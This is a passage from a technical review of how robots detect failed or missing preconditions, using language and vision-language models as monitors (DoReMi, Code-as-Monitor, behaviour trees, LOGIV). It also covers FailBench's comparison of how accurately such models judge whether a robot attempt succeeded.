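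Code-as-Monitor gained most where the robot had to count objects or measure an angle. To sweep half the blocks, it counts the tracked points inside the target area and stops the arm at the right moment, while GPT-4o has to estimate the number from an image. The best evidence comes from the real-robot tests, where each system had 240 runs and Code-as-Monitor beat a baseline that worked fairly well by 20.4 points.

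The results from RLBench, the third simulator, deserve much less weight. Zhou and colleagues added no disturbances there and relied on the robot's natural failures. Whenever the monitor reported a failure, they discarded the run and started another. The success rate (97.1 per cent, against 91.3 without a monitor) therefore measures how well the monitor picked out bad runs, not whether the robot recovered from them. DoReMi's figure is also exactly 3.3 points below the unmonitored robot's on each of the six tasks, which is odd for separate measurements, and the paper doesn't explain it.

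### Delay, false alarms and fast events

Frequent checks give the VLM more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly reports a violation in 1 per cent of checks, and the errors are independent, a 20-second walk with 100 checks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. DoReMi therefore stops the robot only when the VLM reports the same violation in consecutive images. Requiring two reports in a row would cut that chance to about 1 per cent. The benefit is smaller in practice, since errors on nearly identical images are rarely independent.

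The main text of *DoReMi* gives the number of images as two, but the appendix gives four. In stacking runs with a placement error of up to 3 centimetres and a 15 per cent chance of a drop each second, the rule raised success from 33 to 44 per cent and cut the average time from 40.6 to 29.3 seconds.

Guo and colleagues' counts for all the stacking tests add up to 45 false alarms in 3,298 normal situations (1.4 per cent) and 28 missed violations out of 588 (4.8 per cent). When the only disturbance was a slight placement error, all four alarms were false. The counts can't include every check, because the undisturbed runs alone would have produced more than 1,700 checks at 0.2-second intervals, and the paper lists 150 results for them. The error rate per check is therefore unknown. The scenes were simple, with a few coloured blocks on a table, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy in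 other settings, which FailBench measures.

False alarms did more damage in Zhou and colleagues' tests. After the robot placed a green block on a red one, their version of DoReMi wrongly concluded that the green block had come off, so the robot repeated the step. In the tea task, DoReMi failed all 40 runs, including the ten undisturbed ones, while the robot without a monitor succeeded in seven. When the task was to close a gap with a rope, DoReMi succeeded in 58 per cent of runs and took 66 seconds, while Inner Monologue succeeded in 68 per cent and took 42 seconds. Replacing BLIP with GPT-4o may also have slowed DoReMi. The times for the pen and book tasks and for the real robot include the delay of calling the model, but those for the block tasks don't.

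Code-as-Monitor avoids most of this delay by calling GPT-4o at the start of each step and then running ordinary code. It used about 25,800 tokens for the pen task, less than half of DoReMi's 54,500. But GPT-4o can write a faulty test, and in the sweeping task the tracker confused blocks that were close together.

Even with a check every 0.2 seconds, DoReMi can take up to 0.4 seconds to report a violation if it needs two images, and a bowl dropped from 75 centimetres hits the floor in about that time. The check can stop the robot from walking on without the bowl, but it can't keep the soup from spilling. A brief tilt is even harder to catch, because the bowl may be level again by the next image. Code-as-Monitor can detect the tilt afterwards from the bowl's recorded positions, provided the tracker followed the bowl through the tilt and GPT-4o wrote a constraint about tilting.

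### Conditions the model doesn't write

Constraints such as "the pan must be level" and "nothing is in the way" improve on a plan that only names actions, and nobody had to list them for the particular task. We can reasonably expect a language model to find conditions that its own plan omitted, because writing constraints requires it to work out what must stay true while the robot acts, and not only what the robot should do next.

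The same model writes both the plan and the constraints, from much the same information, so it may leave the same preconditions out of both. If 20% of the preconditions missing from its plans were also missing from its constraints, the constraints would cover the other 80%, but if the overlap were 90%, they would cover only 10%. Neither DoReMi nor Code-as-Monitor measures this overlap or tests a violation of a condition that the model left out of its constraints.

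DoReMi's published examples give some reason to doubt that a language model can think of conditions the plan left out. Most of the constraints are effects of skills already in the plan: "pick up the box" adds "the robot is holding the box", and "open the fridge" adds "the fridge is open". If the planner leaves out "open the microwave", no step adds "the microwave is open". At least one version of the paper is also inconsistent about where the constraints came from. According to the method section, the language model generates them, but the appendix gives templates for adding and removing them, and the limitations discussion leaves automatic generation to future work. DoReMi's success rates are therefore better evidence that checking conditions during a step helps than that a language model can think of those conditions.

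In Code-as-Monitor, GPT-4o wrote the constraints from a prompt that included examples for picking up and stacking a block, along with an instruction to avoid "overly detailed constraints". That instruction is sensible because every extra constraint can cause false alarms, but it also makes omissions more likely. Before each step, the system tests that every branch of the new code runs without an error, but this test can't reveal a missing condition. The disturbances, such as tilting the teapot or moving the pen, violated conditions that follow fairly directly from the task.

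Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of an omitted precondition when they removed whole categories of constraint. Without the constraints used to foresee failures, success fell from 47.5 to 42.5 per cent in the pen task and from 65.0 to 57.5 per cent in the book task. The differences are only two or three runs in 40 and could be chance. The average time rose by more than half in both tasks, from 102 to 158 seconds and from 93 to 148. The remaining constraints presumably caught many of the failures after they happened, and the robot could pick up a fallen pen and try again. Omitting a precondition may therefore mainly slow the robot down, if the damage is reversible and the model still writes a constraint about the effect.

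Code-as-Monitor would miss some conditions even if GPT-4o thought of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly when nothing visibly moves or turns, as when a gripper pulls on a drawer in the wrong direction, and that it ignores running water and sound. A microwave's lack of power would be equally hard to detect, because the points on the microwave stay in place whether or not it is heating the soup.

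Yin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LangPert*, object that systems such as DoReMi check each skill in isolation and overlook other changes in the workspace. In their example, a robot is packing objects into a brown box when a second brown box appears. Each step still seems to succeed, but the robot starts filling the wrong box. After each step, LangPert uses a VLM to check whether anything unexpected happened, based on four frames from each of two cameras. The planner then assesses whether any change affects the task.

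The broader question of what changed during a step covers changes that nobody wrote a constraint for, but it is harder to answer. In simulated stacking runs where objects moved unexpectedly and the robot sometimes dropped them, LangPert succeeded 61.2 per cent of the time with its VLM's reports and 76.8 per cent with perfect ones. Yin and colleagues had trained the VLM on simulated examples of the same three kinds of change that they tested, which were added, removed and moved objects. They found it less reliable on unfamiliar changes that required precise counting or spatial reasoning. Even a correct answer wouldn't mention a plate that was in the microwave before the step began, because the plate isn't a change.

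## Adding a missing precondition to the plan after a failure or a doubt

DKPROMPT's planner would keep trying to put a bowl into an occupied microwave because "the microwave is empty" is not on its list of preconditions. The robot could stop repeating the attempt by adding that condition to the list. Several systems use a language model or a VLM to propose such additions, and some save them for later runs. The earliest of these systems stored the robot's plan as a behaviour tree.

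### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a control structure in which conditions determine which actions run, and the robot tests those conditions repeatedly while it works. A signal called a tick travels from the root of the tree to its branches, and each node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node ticks its children from left to right until one fails, while a fallback node does so until one succeeds. A precondition can therefore be a fallback node whose children are the test "Is the door open?" and the action "open the door". If the door is open, the robot skips the action. If someone shuts the door later, the test fails on the next tick and the action runs.

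A reactive planner builds the tree backwards from the goal, much as STRIPS did. It finds a skill that achieves the goal, places that skill's preconditions before it, and does the same for each precondition. If nobody wrote down a precondition, the tree won't include it.

Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, used GPT-4 to identify the missing precondition when an action fails. Their system gives GPT-4 the error message, a short description of the scene and the conditions it may choose from, and the planner inserts the chosen condition before the failed action. In one example, a robot can't grasp a blue cube because a red cube is on top of it. GPT-4 proposes the precondition that nothing is on top of the blue cube, and the planner adds steps to lift the red one off. The robot is then holding the red cube, which violates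 an existing precondition of grasping, so the planner also adds steps to put it down.

GPT-4 identified the missing preconditions in all ten trials of each of the ten test scenarios. It was responding to a failure that the system had already detected, so the test doesn't measure how often a robot would notice a failure.

### A blocked hole, from diagnosis to revised tree

Two later papers use a VLM to look for the problem in camera images. In *Addressing Failures in Robotics using Vision-Based Language Models (VLMs) and Behavior Trees* (Ahmad, Styrud and Krueger, 2024), the VLM examines the plan once, before the robot moves. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) adds checks during the run.

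In the main example, a robot has to put a blue object into a hole in a green one, but a black cube is blocking the hole. The original tree has the robot grasp the blue object and place it, without requiring the hole to be empty.

1. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras, a scene graph, the tree, the robot's skills and the conditions it can test. It reports that the plan may fail.
2. It identifies "place" as the skill that will fail, because the tree doesn't ensure that the hole is free.
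3. It proposes ~occupied(hole), meaning "the hole is not occupied", as a new precondition of "place".
4. The planner finds skills that make this condition true and adds them to the tree.

In simplified form, the revised tree looks like this:

```
Fallback
  Is the blue object inside the green one?
  Sequence
    Fallback                                  (new)
      Is the hole free?                       (new)
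      Take the black cube away                (new)
    Fallback
      Is the robot holding the blue object?
      Grasp the blue object
    Place the blue object in the hole
```

The robot first removes the cube. On later ticks the hole is free, so the robot moves on to grasping and placing. In a future run with a free hole, the new branch adds only one test. If a red object is in the hole instead, the same condition fails, so GPT-4o doesn't have to work out the cause again.

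Sometimes the robot has no skill that can remove the obstacle. If it can't pick the obstacle up, for example, GPT-4o may suggest a new skill called "push" and supply a code template with preconditions and effects. The template still has to be developed into a working skill, and Ahmad and colleagues leave automatic skill generation to future work.

### What each check caught

The check before the run can detect a cube that is already blocking the hole, but not problems that arise later, such as a person putting a red object into the gripper a minute later or the blue object landing on top of the hole instead of inside it. The checks during the run cover such cases by testing each skill's listed preconditions and effects, as TPVQA does, and also looking for preconditions missing from the list.

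Ahmad and colleagues tested both kinds of check on an ABB YuMi robot, in tasks that involved inserting a peg, sorting objects and putting something in a drawer. They used 16 prerecorded failure cases and repeated each ten times.

| | Before the run only | During the run only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 31.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 31.25% | 100% | 100% |
| New skills suggested correctly | 50% | 100% | 100% |

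The 31.25 per cent figure is exactly five cases out of 16, so the early check probably caught the same five each time. Repeating a recorded case shows whether GPT-4o's answers are stable, but it doesn't add new situations, and 16 cases are too few to claim near-perfect reliability. The paper also doesn't explain how a prerecorded failure could end in a completed task. The researchers saw no false alarms when they ran each task ten times without a failure. If that means 30 runs in all, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

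Removing the images lowered success only to 95 per cent, while removing the scene graph lowered it to 91.25 per cent. GPT-4o could evidently solve most cases from the written description, as long as the description was accurate.

Combining the two checks was no more successful than checking only during the run, but the early check avoids wasted work. If the robot has already grasped the blue object when it discovers an obstacle that it can't pick up, it has to put the blue object down before it can push the obstacle away. Ahmad and colleagues say that relying on late checks takes more time and more calls to the VLM, but they don't give figures.

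Their system also limits GPT-4o to conditions that the robot's model of the world already contains. The description of "place" left out ~occupied(hole), but the robot already had a way to represent an occupied hole. If a robot can test what is inside a microwave, the same method could add "the microwave is empty", and that condition would end DKPROMPT's loop. The method couldn't add "the microwave has power" without a test for power.

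### A sensing step before an uncertain action

A robot can also act on a doubt before anything has gone wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, propose a system that looks for world-state mismatches, where a person's instruction presupposes something that the robot's information doesn't support. Let W_h be the world as the instruction assumes it to be, and W_r the robot's record of it. An assumption φ is a mismatch if

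W_h ⊨ φ but W_r ⊭ φ.

φ follows from what the person assumes but not from what the robot has established. Even a true assumption can therefore count as a mismatch if the robot has no evidence for it.

GPT-4 Turbo first lists the assumptions behind the instruction and the evidence that would test them. The system then writes a plan, inserting a sensing action before any step whose assumptions are uncertain. Once the robot has the evidence, GPT-4 Turbo discards the suspected problems that the evidence doesn't support. The robot then carries on, asks a question, refuses or suggests an alternative.

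For example, a person says "I'm thirsty. Pass me the water", and the only cup in view is opaque. The robot can't see whether it contains water, so it checks the cup's weight before handing it over. If the cup is too light, the robot tells the person and offers to add water or bring another drink.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested ten scenes five times each, with small changes in the positions of objects and in hidden states such as the water level. The system gave the expected response in 44 of the 50 trials. It made no mistakes when the problem was visible, such as a toy too large for a cup, and it made one mistake with the opaque cup. Four of the six errors came from two scenes in which people wanted opposite things.

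Three people also judged, without seeing the system's output, whether the robot should intervene before acting. The full system agreed with them in 86 per cent of trials. A language model that gathered no evidence agreed in 42 per cent, and a version that reacted only to visible failures agreed in 10 per cent. However, nearly all the scenes were designed to contain a mismatch. A robot that always intervened would probably have scored well too, so the test is a poor measure of how often the system would interrupt people for no reason.

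There is little evidence that the sensing steps themselves help. When the researchers removed the stage that inserts them, the system identified the mismatch in three of five trials instead of all five. In the main results, the figure is four of five for what appears to be the same cup scene, so the real difference could easily be zero.

Some evidence can come from other devices, such as a smart light that reports whether it is on. In a test without a robot, GPT-4 Turbo identified the mismatch in 58 of 60 trials when its prompt included such facts and in 10 of 60 when it didn't. This is unsurprising, since the facts usually contained the answer. But these devices extend what a robot can check. For example, a smart plug that measures current could show whether the microwave has power, which a camera often can't.

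The system can test only the assumptions that GPT-4 Turbo lists. If the list leaves out the possibility that the microwave might be full, the plan won't include a step to check inside. Code-as-Monitor has the same weakness, since one model writes both the plan and the conditions to watch. The sensing steps also apply only to a single plan, and the published procedure doesn't add anything to the robot's skill descriptions for next time.

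### LOGIV: repairing only the affected steps

When a condition fails, the robot in *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of its plan to decide how much of the plan to change. In the paper's running example, a two-armed robot builds a toy bridge by placing supports and laying a beam across them. An arrow labelled with the condition that the beam needs connects "place the supports" to "place the beam". Other arrows record the order in which actions must use a shared arm or gripper.

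GPT-4o extracts facts from the camera images before and after each action. The system uses these facts to test the action's preconditions and effects, and then tests whether the remaining steps can still rely on the effects of earlier actions. Suppose the robot grasps the beam but knocks a support out of place. The grasp passes its own test, but the graph shows that a later step still needs the support. If the images don't settle a question, the robot can look up to three more times, and it stops if the answer is still unclear.

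To repair the plan, LOGIV keeps as many of the unfinished actions as it can. It works backwards from the goal, using the same rule as PLANEX's kernels, to calculate what must hold before those actions can resume. A classical planner then looks for steps that achieve these conditions from the current state, and a separate program checks the combined plan. In the bridge example, the robot puts the support back and then continues with the beam. SAGE also makes local repairs, but limits them by sub-goal instead of tracing which steps depend on the lost condition.

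Lu and colleagues tested LOGIV with three learned low-level policies on ten tasks from each of two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin V2 and BiCoord. They compared it with adapted versions of LERa, a behaviour-tree method, and VeriGraph, which checks plans against a scene graph. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged here over the three policies.

| | RoboTwin, undisturbed | RoboTwin, disturbed | BiCoord, undisturbed | BiCoord, disturbed |
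|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 71.7 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 37.7 |
| Adapted VeriGraph | 78.0 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 43.7 |
| Adapted LERa | 77.0 | 67.7 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| Behaviour tree | 77.3 | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| LOGIV | 82.3 | 71.7 | 57.7 | 50.0 |

Across the 600 disturbed episodes, the policies succeeded 263 times on their own, 344 times with the behaviour tree and 365 times with LOGIV. Checking and repairing clearly helped, but LOGIV's lead over the behaviour tree is small enough to be due to chance.

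With one of the policies on RoboTwin, removing LOGIV's check on earlier effects lowered success in disturbed runs from 60 to 48 per cent. Rewriting all the remaining steps instead of only the affected ones lowered success to 54 per cent and made the robot repeat an average of 1.6 completed actions whose effects still held, compared with 0.2 for LOGIV.

On real robots, success rose from 12 to 17 of 30 trials, though the difference could be due to chance. In the block-building task, the arm sometimes displaced a block it had already placed, and LOGIV had the robot restore it. Success at plugging in a network cable rose only from two to three of ten trials. The plug was usually lined up but didn't go in, and a better plan can't fix that failure.

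LOGIV keeps its list of preconditions fixed throughout. It can restore a listed condition that has stopped holding, but it wouldn't empty the microwave unless the list required it to be empty. The adapted behaviour tree also inserted actions only for conditions that the plan already required, so the comparison doesn't test the ability to discover new preconditions.

### When the planner finds no plan at all

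Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, use a language model to search the planning domain for gaps. In a task to heat a bowl of soup in a microwave, they deleted the action that starts the microwave, and a classical planner correctly reported that it could find no plan. They then gave the domain to Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a general instruction to look for preconditions that no action could satisfy. Claude found that no action could make "microwave-on" true and proposed an action to turn the microwave on.

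Claude also wrote a plan that used the new action, and Bachner and Gamliel call this plan complete and correct. In it, the robot opens the door, puts the bowl in, turns the microwave on, waits, takes the bowl out and closes the door. The microwave therefore runs with its door open. Claude added the missing action but, in the same answer, left out one of that action's most obvious preconditions, that the door be closed.

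This search also starts when the planner can't find a plan, which a missing precondition seldom causes. Deleting an action can make a task unsolvable, but deleting a precondition makes the task easier for the planner to solve. If the domain lacks "the microwave is empty", the planner finds a plan even when the microwave is full. Bachner and Gamliel do have the language model review successful plans, but mainly for household norms rather than for whether the plan will work. In their example, the model adds a step to close the fridge after taking out a beer.

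The system stores each repair and reuses it when the same starting state and goal recur. This memory is narrower than a precondition attached to a skill. According to the abstract, the system produces more valid plans and has a higher success rate, but the paper supports this with individual demonstrations and gives no success rates.

### Keeping what the robot has discovered

A condition that stays in the tree or the skill description can prevent the same failure indefinitely. With retrying or one-off replanning, the robot may have to fail again in the next run before it gets help. *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey from 2023 that now covers later work, describes the system of Styrud and colleagues as making the robot's policy more robust with every failure. That is true only if the diagnosis is right. Verifying that a revised tree satisfies the new condition before acting doesn't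 establish that the action needed the condition.

Suppose a bowl of soup slips from the gripper because it is wet. A VLM detects the spoon in the bowl and wrongly adds the precondition "the bowl is empty" to the skill of picking up bowls. From then on, the robot pours out the soup before lifting any bowl. The mistake is hard to discover because the robot never again tries to lift a full bowl. A wrong rule affects every later run, whereas a retry based on a wrong diagnosis wastes only one attempt. If nine diagnoses in ten are right and the errors are independent, a robot that has added 20 rules has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one wrong one.

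Earlier runs offer some protection. If the robot has a record of lifting full bowls, the new rule contradicts it. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) builds this kind of test into its definition of the repair problem, which pairs the faulty domain with plans that should work and plans that should fail. *SkillWrapper* (2025) derives preconditions from successful attempts directly:

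PRE(a) = ⋂ᵢ Λ(sᵢ),

where Λ(sᵢ) is the set of conditions that held before successful attempt i. An action's preconditions are then whatever held every time it worked, and each new kind of success can only shorten the list. If a failed attempt satisfied the whole list too, the robot's existing conditions can't explain the failure, and it needs a new one.

In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained robots to identify missing preconditions after a failure. In their example, a robot fails to pick up a hammer because it is in a closed drawer. Through trial and error in simulation, the robot learns to pull the drawer open. It then has to learn which condition made the pickup possible. "The drawer is open" fits this experience, but so does "the hammer is in an open drawer", which would be useless for putting something else away. To distinguish between the two, the system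 creates further situations, such as an empty open drawer. Robots trained this way completed an average of 70 per cent of new tasks in four simulated environments.

This is much safer than accepting the first plausible diagnosis, but it requires many attempts. Li and colleagues also assume that the robot can detect each failure, identify the object responsible and reset the scene during training, but a robot in a kitchen can't rely on being able to do any of these.

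Every method that learns from a failure also needs the robot to detect the first violation and get through it without serious damage. Trying to put an object into an occupied hole usually does no harm, but a metal spoon in a running microwave may ruin the appliance before the robot can add a rule about metal. Styrud and colleagues can run a new plan in simulation first, so that the failure happens there. They note that this catches only the errors the simulation is complete enough to show. For example, it would miss the problem with the spoon if the simulated microwave didn't spark.

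## FailBench: how often vision-language models judge a robot's attempt correctly

Most of the repairs described so far depend on a monitor detecting that something is wrong. FailBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests how well VLMs do this on recordings of many robots and tasks. Even the best model misjudges about one attempt in four.

### Asking whether the robot succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering a question about a short video, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" They used Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and trained its vision layers on videos in which people had marked the moment of success.

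In one test, a robot arm inserted or removed gears of three sizes, for six tasks in total. Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with image classifiers that a robotics team had built separately for each task. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the tasks.

| Test recordings | Separate classifiers | Trained Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and scene as in training | 97–99% | 82–96% |
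| New camera angle | 51–86% | 76–91% |
| Extra objects in view | 72–94% | 82–96% |

The first row overstates how well both methods perform, because its test set includes all the training recordings. With the camera moved, some of the separate classifiers did no better than chance, while Flamingo's score fell by less than 8 points on every task.

In a simulated household, Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 85.0 per cent on familiar tasks performed by new agents, but 59.3 per cent on tasks missing from the training data. Without training on household videos, its accuracy was close to chance. Du and colleagues intended the detector mainly for training and evaluating robots, and they called for a study of how false positives and false negatives affect learning before anyone used it that way.

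### Training on manufactured failures

Robot datasets contain few failures, so later researchers created failures themselves. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, took successful demonstrations in a simulator and made them fail in seven ways. The gripper fails to close or loses its grip, the arm stops in the wrong position, turns to the wrong angle or doesn't turn, the steps run in the wrong order, or the robot handles the wrong object. In one example of the wrong order, the robot violates a precondition by carrying a cube to a drawer it hasn't yet opened.

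They used 49,000 of these examples to train a VLM, also called AHA, that judges each step and explains any failure. On questions adapted from RoboFail's real recordings, AHA judged 64.3 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 57.1 per cent for GPT-4o when given five worked examples. These percentages are consistent with a set of 56 questions, which would make AHA's lead only four questions. Duan and colleagues say that AHA's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

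Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained one VLM to check both plans and steps:

- Plan check: (I_start, T, P) → correct or incorrect
- Step check: (I_start, I_end, T, Pᵢ) → success or failure

T is the task, P is the whole plan, and Pᵢ is one of its steps. I_start and I_end are the before and after images. The plan check therefore happens before the robot moves and uses a single view of the scene.

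To make faulty plans, Pacaud and colleagues started from correct ones and changed an object, changed a target, reordered the steps, deleted a step or added a contradictory one. To make failed steps in simulation, they left the gripper open, made it miss, or had the robot put the right object in the wrong place or move the wrong object. Because they couldn't change the movements in existing real recordings, they either rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched the video or replaced the final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened. This produced more than 36,000 examples, each with a written chain of reasoning.

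On its own test sets, Guardian was correct 85 per cent of the time in simulation and 88 per cent on real recordings, compared with 65 and 69 per cent for the same VLM before training. Pacaud and colleagues also tested it on three sets of real recordings that it hadn't been trained on.

| Test set | Steps: Guardian | Steps: GPT-4o | Plans: Guardian | Plans: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
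| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% | – | – |

Pacaud and colleagues collected UR5-Fail themselves. The RoboFail test has only 30 plans, so the difference between 70 and 67 per cent is a single plan. GPT-4o's 80 per cent on RoboFail steps is far above the 55 per cent that Duan and colleagues measured for it without worked examples. The two groups adapted the recordings differently, and how this is done evidently matters as much as the choice of model.

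Guardian's plan check is its most relevant part for unstated preconditions. It recognized 86 per cent of plans with a missing step, such as a plan to put something in a closed drawer without opening it. But Pacaud and colleagues made those plans by deleting a step from a correct one. They therefore didn't test steps that an ordinary plan would never include, such as the extra step needed to heat soup when the microwave already has a plate in it.

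In the step check, Guardian recognized 91 per cent of successes but only 76 per cent of failures. It did worst when the robot left the right object in the wrong place or state, recognizing 61 per cent of these failures. It recognized 96 per cent of "no progress" failures, but these were easier because the two images in each example were identical. A person who read 300 of Guardian's reasoning traces found that most of its errors began with a wrong description of the images rather than a wrong conclusion from a correct description.

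Guardian also helped a real robot that could replan or repeat a step up to three times. The table totals the results from three tasks.

| Monitor | Undisturbed runs | Runs disturbed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The VLM before training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained VLM raised success when a person interfered, but may have lowered it when nobody did, presumably through false failures.

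### Fourteen sources and thirteen detectors

A detector trained and tested on failures produced in the same way may learn to recognize how they were produced rather than whether the attempt failed. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore built FailBench from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. It contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 are failures and 1,021 are successes. About three-quarters of the failures were unplanned. The rest were deliberate mistakes by a person or a script, or successful recordings that researchers later altered.

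For each attempt, the detector receives the instruction and a recording, usually a video, and classifies the attempt as a success or failure. The people who originally collected the data supplied the labels. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

The main score is the mean balanced accuracy over 13 of the sources, excluding REFLECT's recordings, which are all failures. The table also shows the sources with the highest and lowest average scores.

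| Detector | Type | Mean | Easiest source (RoboFAC) | Hardest source (REASSEMBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
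| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

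Gemini's lead over Gemma is too small to mean much, and Gemma scores higher (0.76 against 0.74) when every attempt counts equally. The detectors ranked in almost the same order on the simulated sources as on the real ones, and scored only about one point higher on the simulated ones.

### Why the specialists did worse

All five detectors trained on robot failures scored below every general model except the smallest. Their size, 3 to 8 billion parameters, explains part of this, but each also scored below the general model it was built from. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Guardian to 8.8 for ViFailback-8B.

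Guardian's near tie depends on two sources that Pacaud and colleagues created, UR5-Fail and the altered real recordings. It scored 0.74 and 0.85 on them, against 0.58 and 0.56 for its base model. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and the base model 0.64. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that training on failures made these models worse outside their own data. For Guardian, an unfamiliar format may also account for some of the loss. It learned to judge steps from images taken before and after, which only those two sources use, and the other 11 are videos.

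FailSense-Calvin-3B shows a larger gap between its accuracy on its developers' own tests and its accuracy on FailBench. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, trained this family of detectors on successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, such as a robot turning a block to the right when the text says left. They report about 90 per cent accuracy on simulated recordings of that kind and 74 per cent on real recordings, the latter only after some further training on real data. On FailBench, the version trained in simulation was no better than chance.

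Published accuracy can also look high because a test set is unbalanced. RoboFAC-7B's published score on real recordings is 80.6 per cent, but 960 of the 1,204 recordings in that set are failures, so a detector that always answers "failure" would score 79.7 per cent. On FailBench's balanced sample of 60 recordings from the same set, RoboFAC-7B identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

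### Visible movement and contact

The models' accuracy varied more with what they had to detect than with the type of robot. When the robot picks up the wrong cup, the final images show that the wrong cup has moved, and the models usually detect the failure. But a peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully in, and the difference may cover only a few dozen pixels in a video of the whole table.

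REASSEMBLE contains many such cases. In it, a person steers a robot arm to insert and remove parts on a standard assembly board. The best score in FailBench's main results is 0.60, and the average over all 13 detectors is 0.52. In later runs with different settings, Gemma scored 0.61, or 0.65 with all but the relevant part of the image blacked out. These differences are small for a test of only 124 attempts, and all the scores are poor.

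The abstract of *FailBench* states the contrast between movement and contact as a general result, but the evidence for it is limited. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't label every failure by type. They base the general claim on a small share of the errors, which they read by hand without a fixed procedure. They acknowledge that the low score on REASSEMBLE might also come from the models' unfamiliarity with the board.

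Guardian recognized the failure in 86 per cent of steps in which the gripper didn't close and 89 per cent of those in which it missed. Both are failures of contact, but the object usually stays where it was, which the second image shows. Contact is presumably hard to judge mainly when it doesn't visibly change where things end up.

A VLM should be fairly good at judging whether the bowl of soup is inside the microwave. It would probably be much worse at judging whether the door has latched or is only resting against the frame. The microwave won't start unless the door has latched. Some false successes show up only in force readings or sound. Four of FailBench's sources include such data, which might help with cases like the latch, but the benchmark uses only images.

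### Which way the errors lean

Navasardyan and colleagues report a systematic bias towards declaring success when the evidence is ambiguous. In one case, a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only next to it, but no answer, and its verdict was still "success". In another case, three cameras filmed a gripper reaching for some grapes. The grapes appeared to be between its jaws from one angle, but the other two views showed them on the table. The model again answered "success".

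In two further examples, the model accepted an attempt even though a precondition was not met. In one, a bowl was upside down throughout the video, and in the other, a knife lay across the opening where an object had to go. The model seems to have checked whether the robot made the right movement and overlooked that the scene made success impossible.

Most of these examples come from Gemma, and the researchers say that nothing in their reading of the errors is statistically supported. Their figures for how much the models' errors overlap allow a rough check. RoboFAC-7B nearly always reports failure, so its errors are nearly all on successful attempts. HY-Embodied-0.5 appears to do the opposite. If two models make A and B errors, and J is the number of shared errors divided by the number of attempts that at least one of them got wrong, then the number they share is

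J(A + B) / (1 + J).

Gemini's overlap is 0.11 with RoboFAC-7B and 0.33 with HY-Embodied-0.5. Gemma's overlap is 0.28 with RoboFAC-7B and 0.14 with HY-Embodied-0.5. These figures imply roughly the following error rates, which do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Failures reported as successes | Successes reported as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 17% | 32% |

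So Gemini is biased towards judging attempts successful, as Guardian was in its own tests. Gemma is biased towards failure overall, even though most of the examples of the bias towards success are Gemma's. Gemma may still favour success in ambiguous cases, but not all VLMs share that bias overall, and two models with nearly equal scores can make opposite kinds of error.

The difference would matter to a robot that checks every step. If these rates applied to each step and the errors were independent, a robot stuck at a shut microwave door would have a 74 per cent chance of wrongly moving on within three attempts with Gemini as its monitor, and a 43 per cent chance with Gemma. Over ten steps that all worked, the chance of at least one false report of failure would be 98 per cent with Gemma and 80 per cent with Gemini. With either model, the robot would need a further check before acting on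 an answer.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, which suggests that too little reasoning didn't cause the errors. Harder cases probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the difference doesn't show that reasoning is useless. When Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian to reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 80 to 83 per cent on steps and from 78 to 84 per cent on plans, but each answer took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.7.

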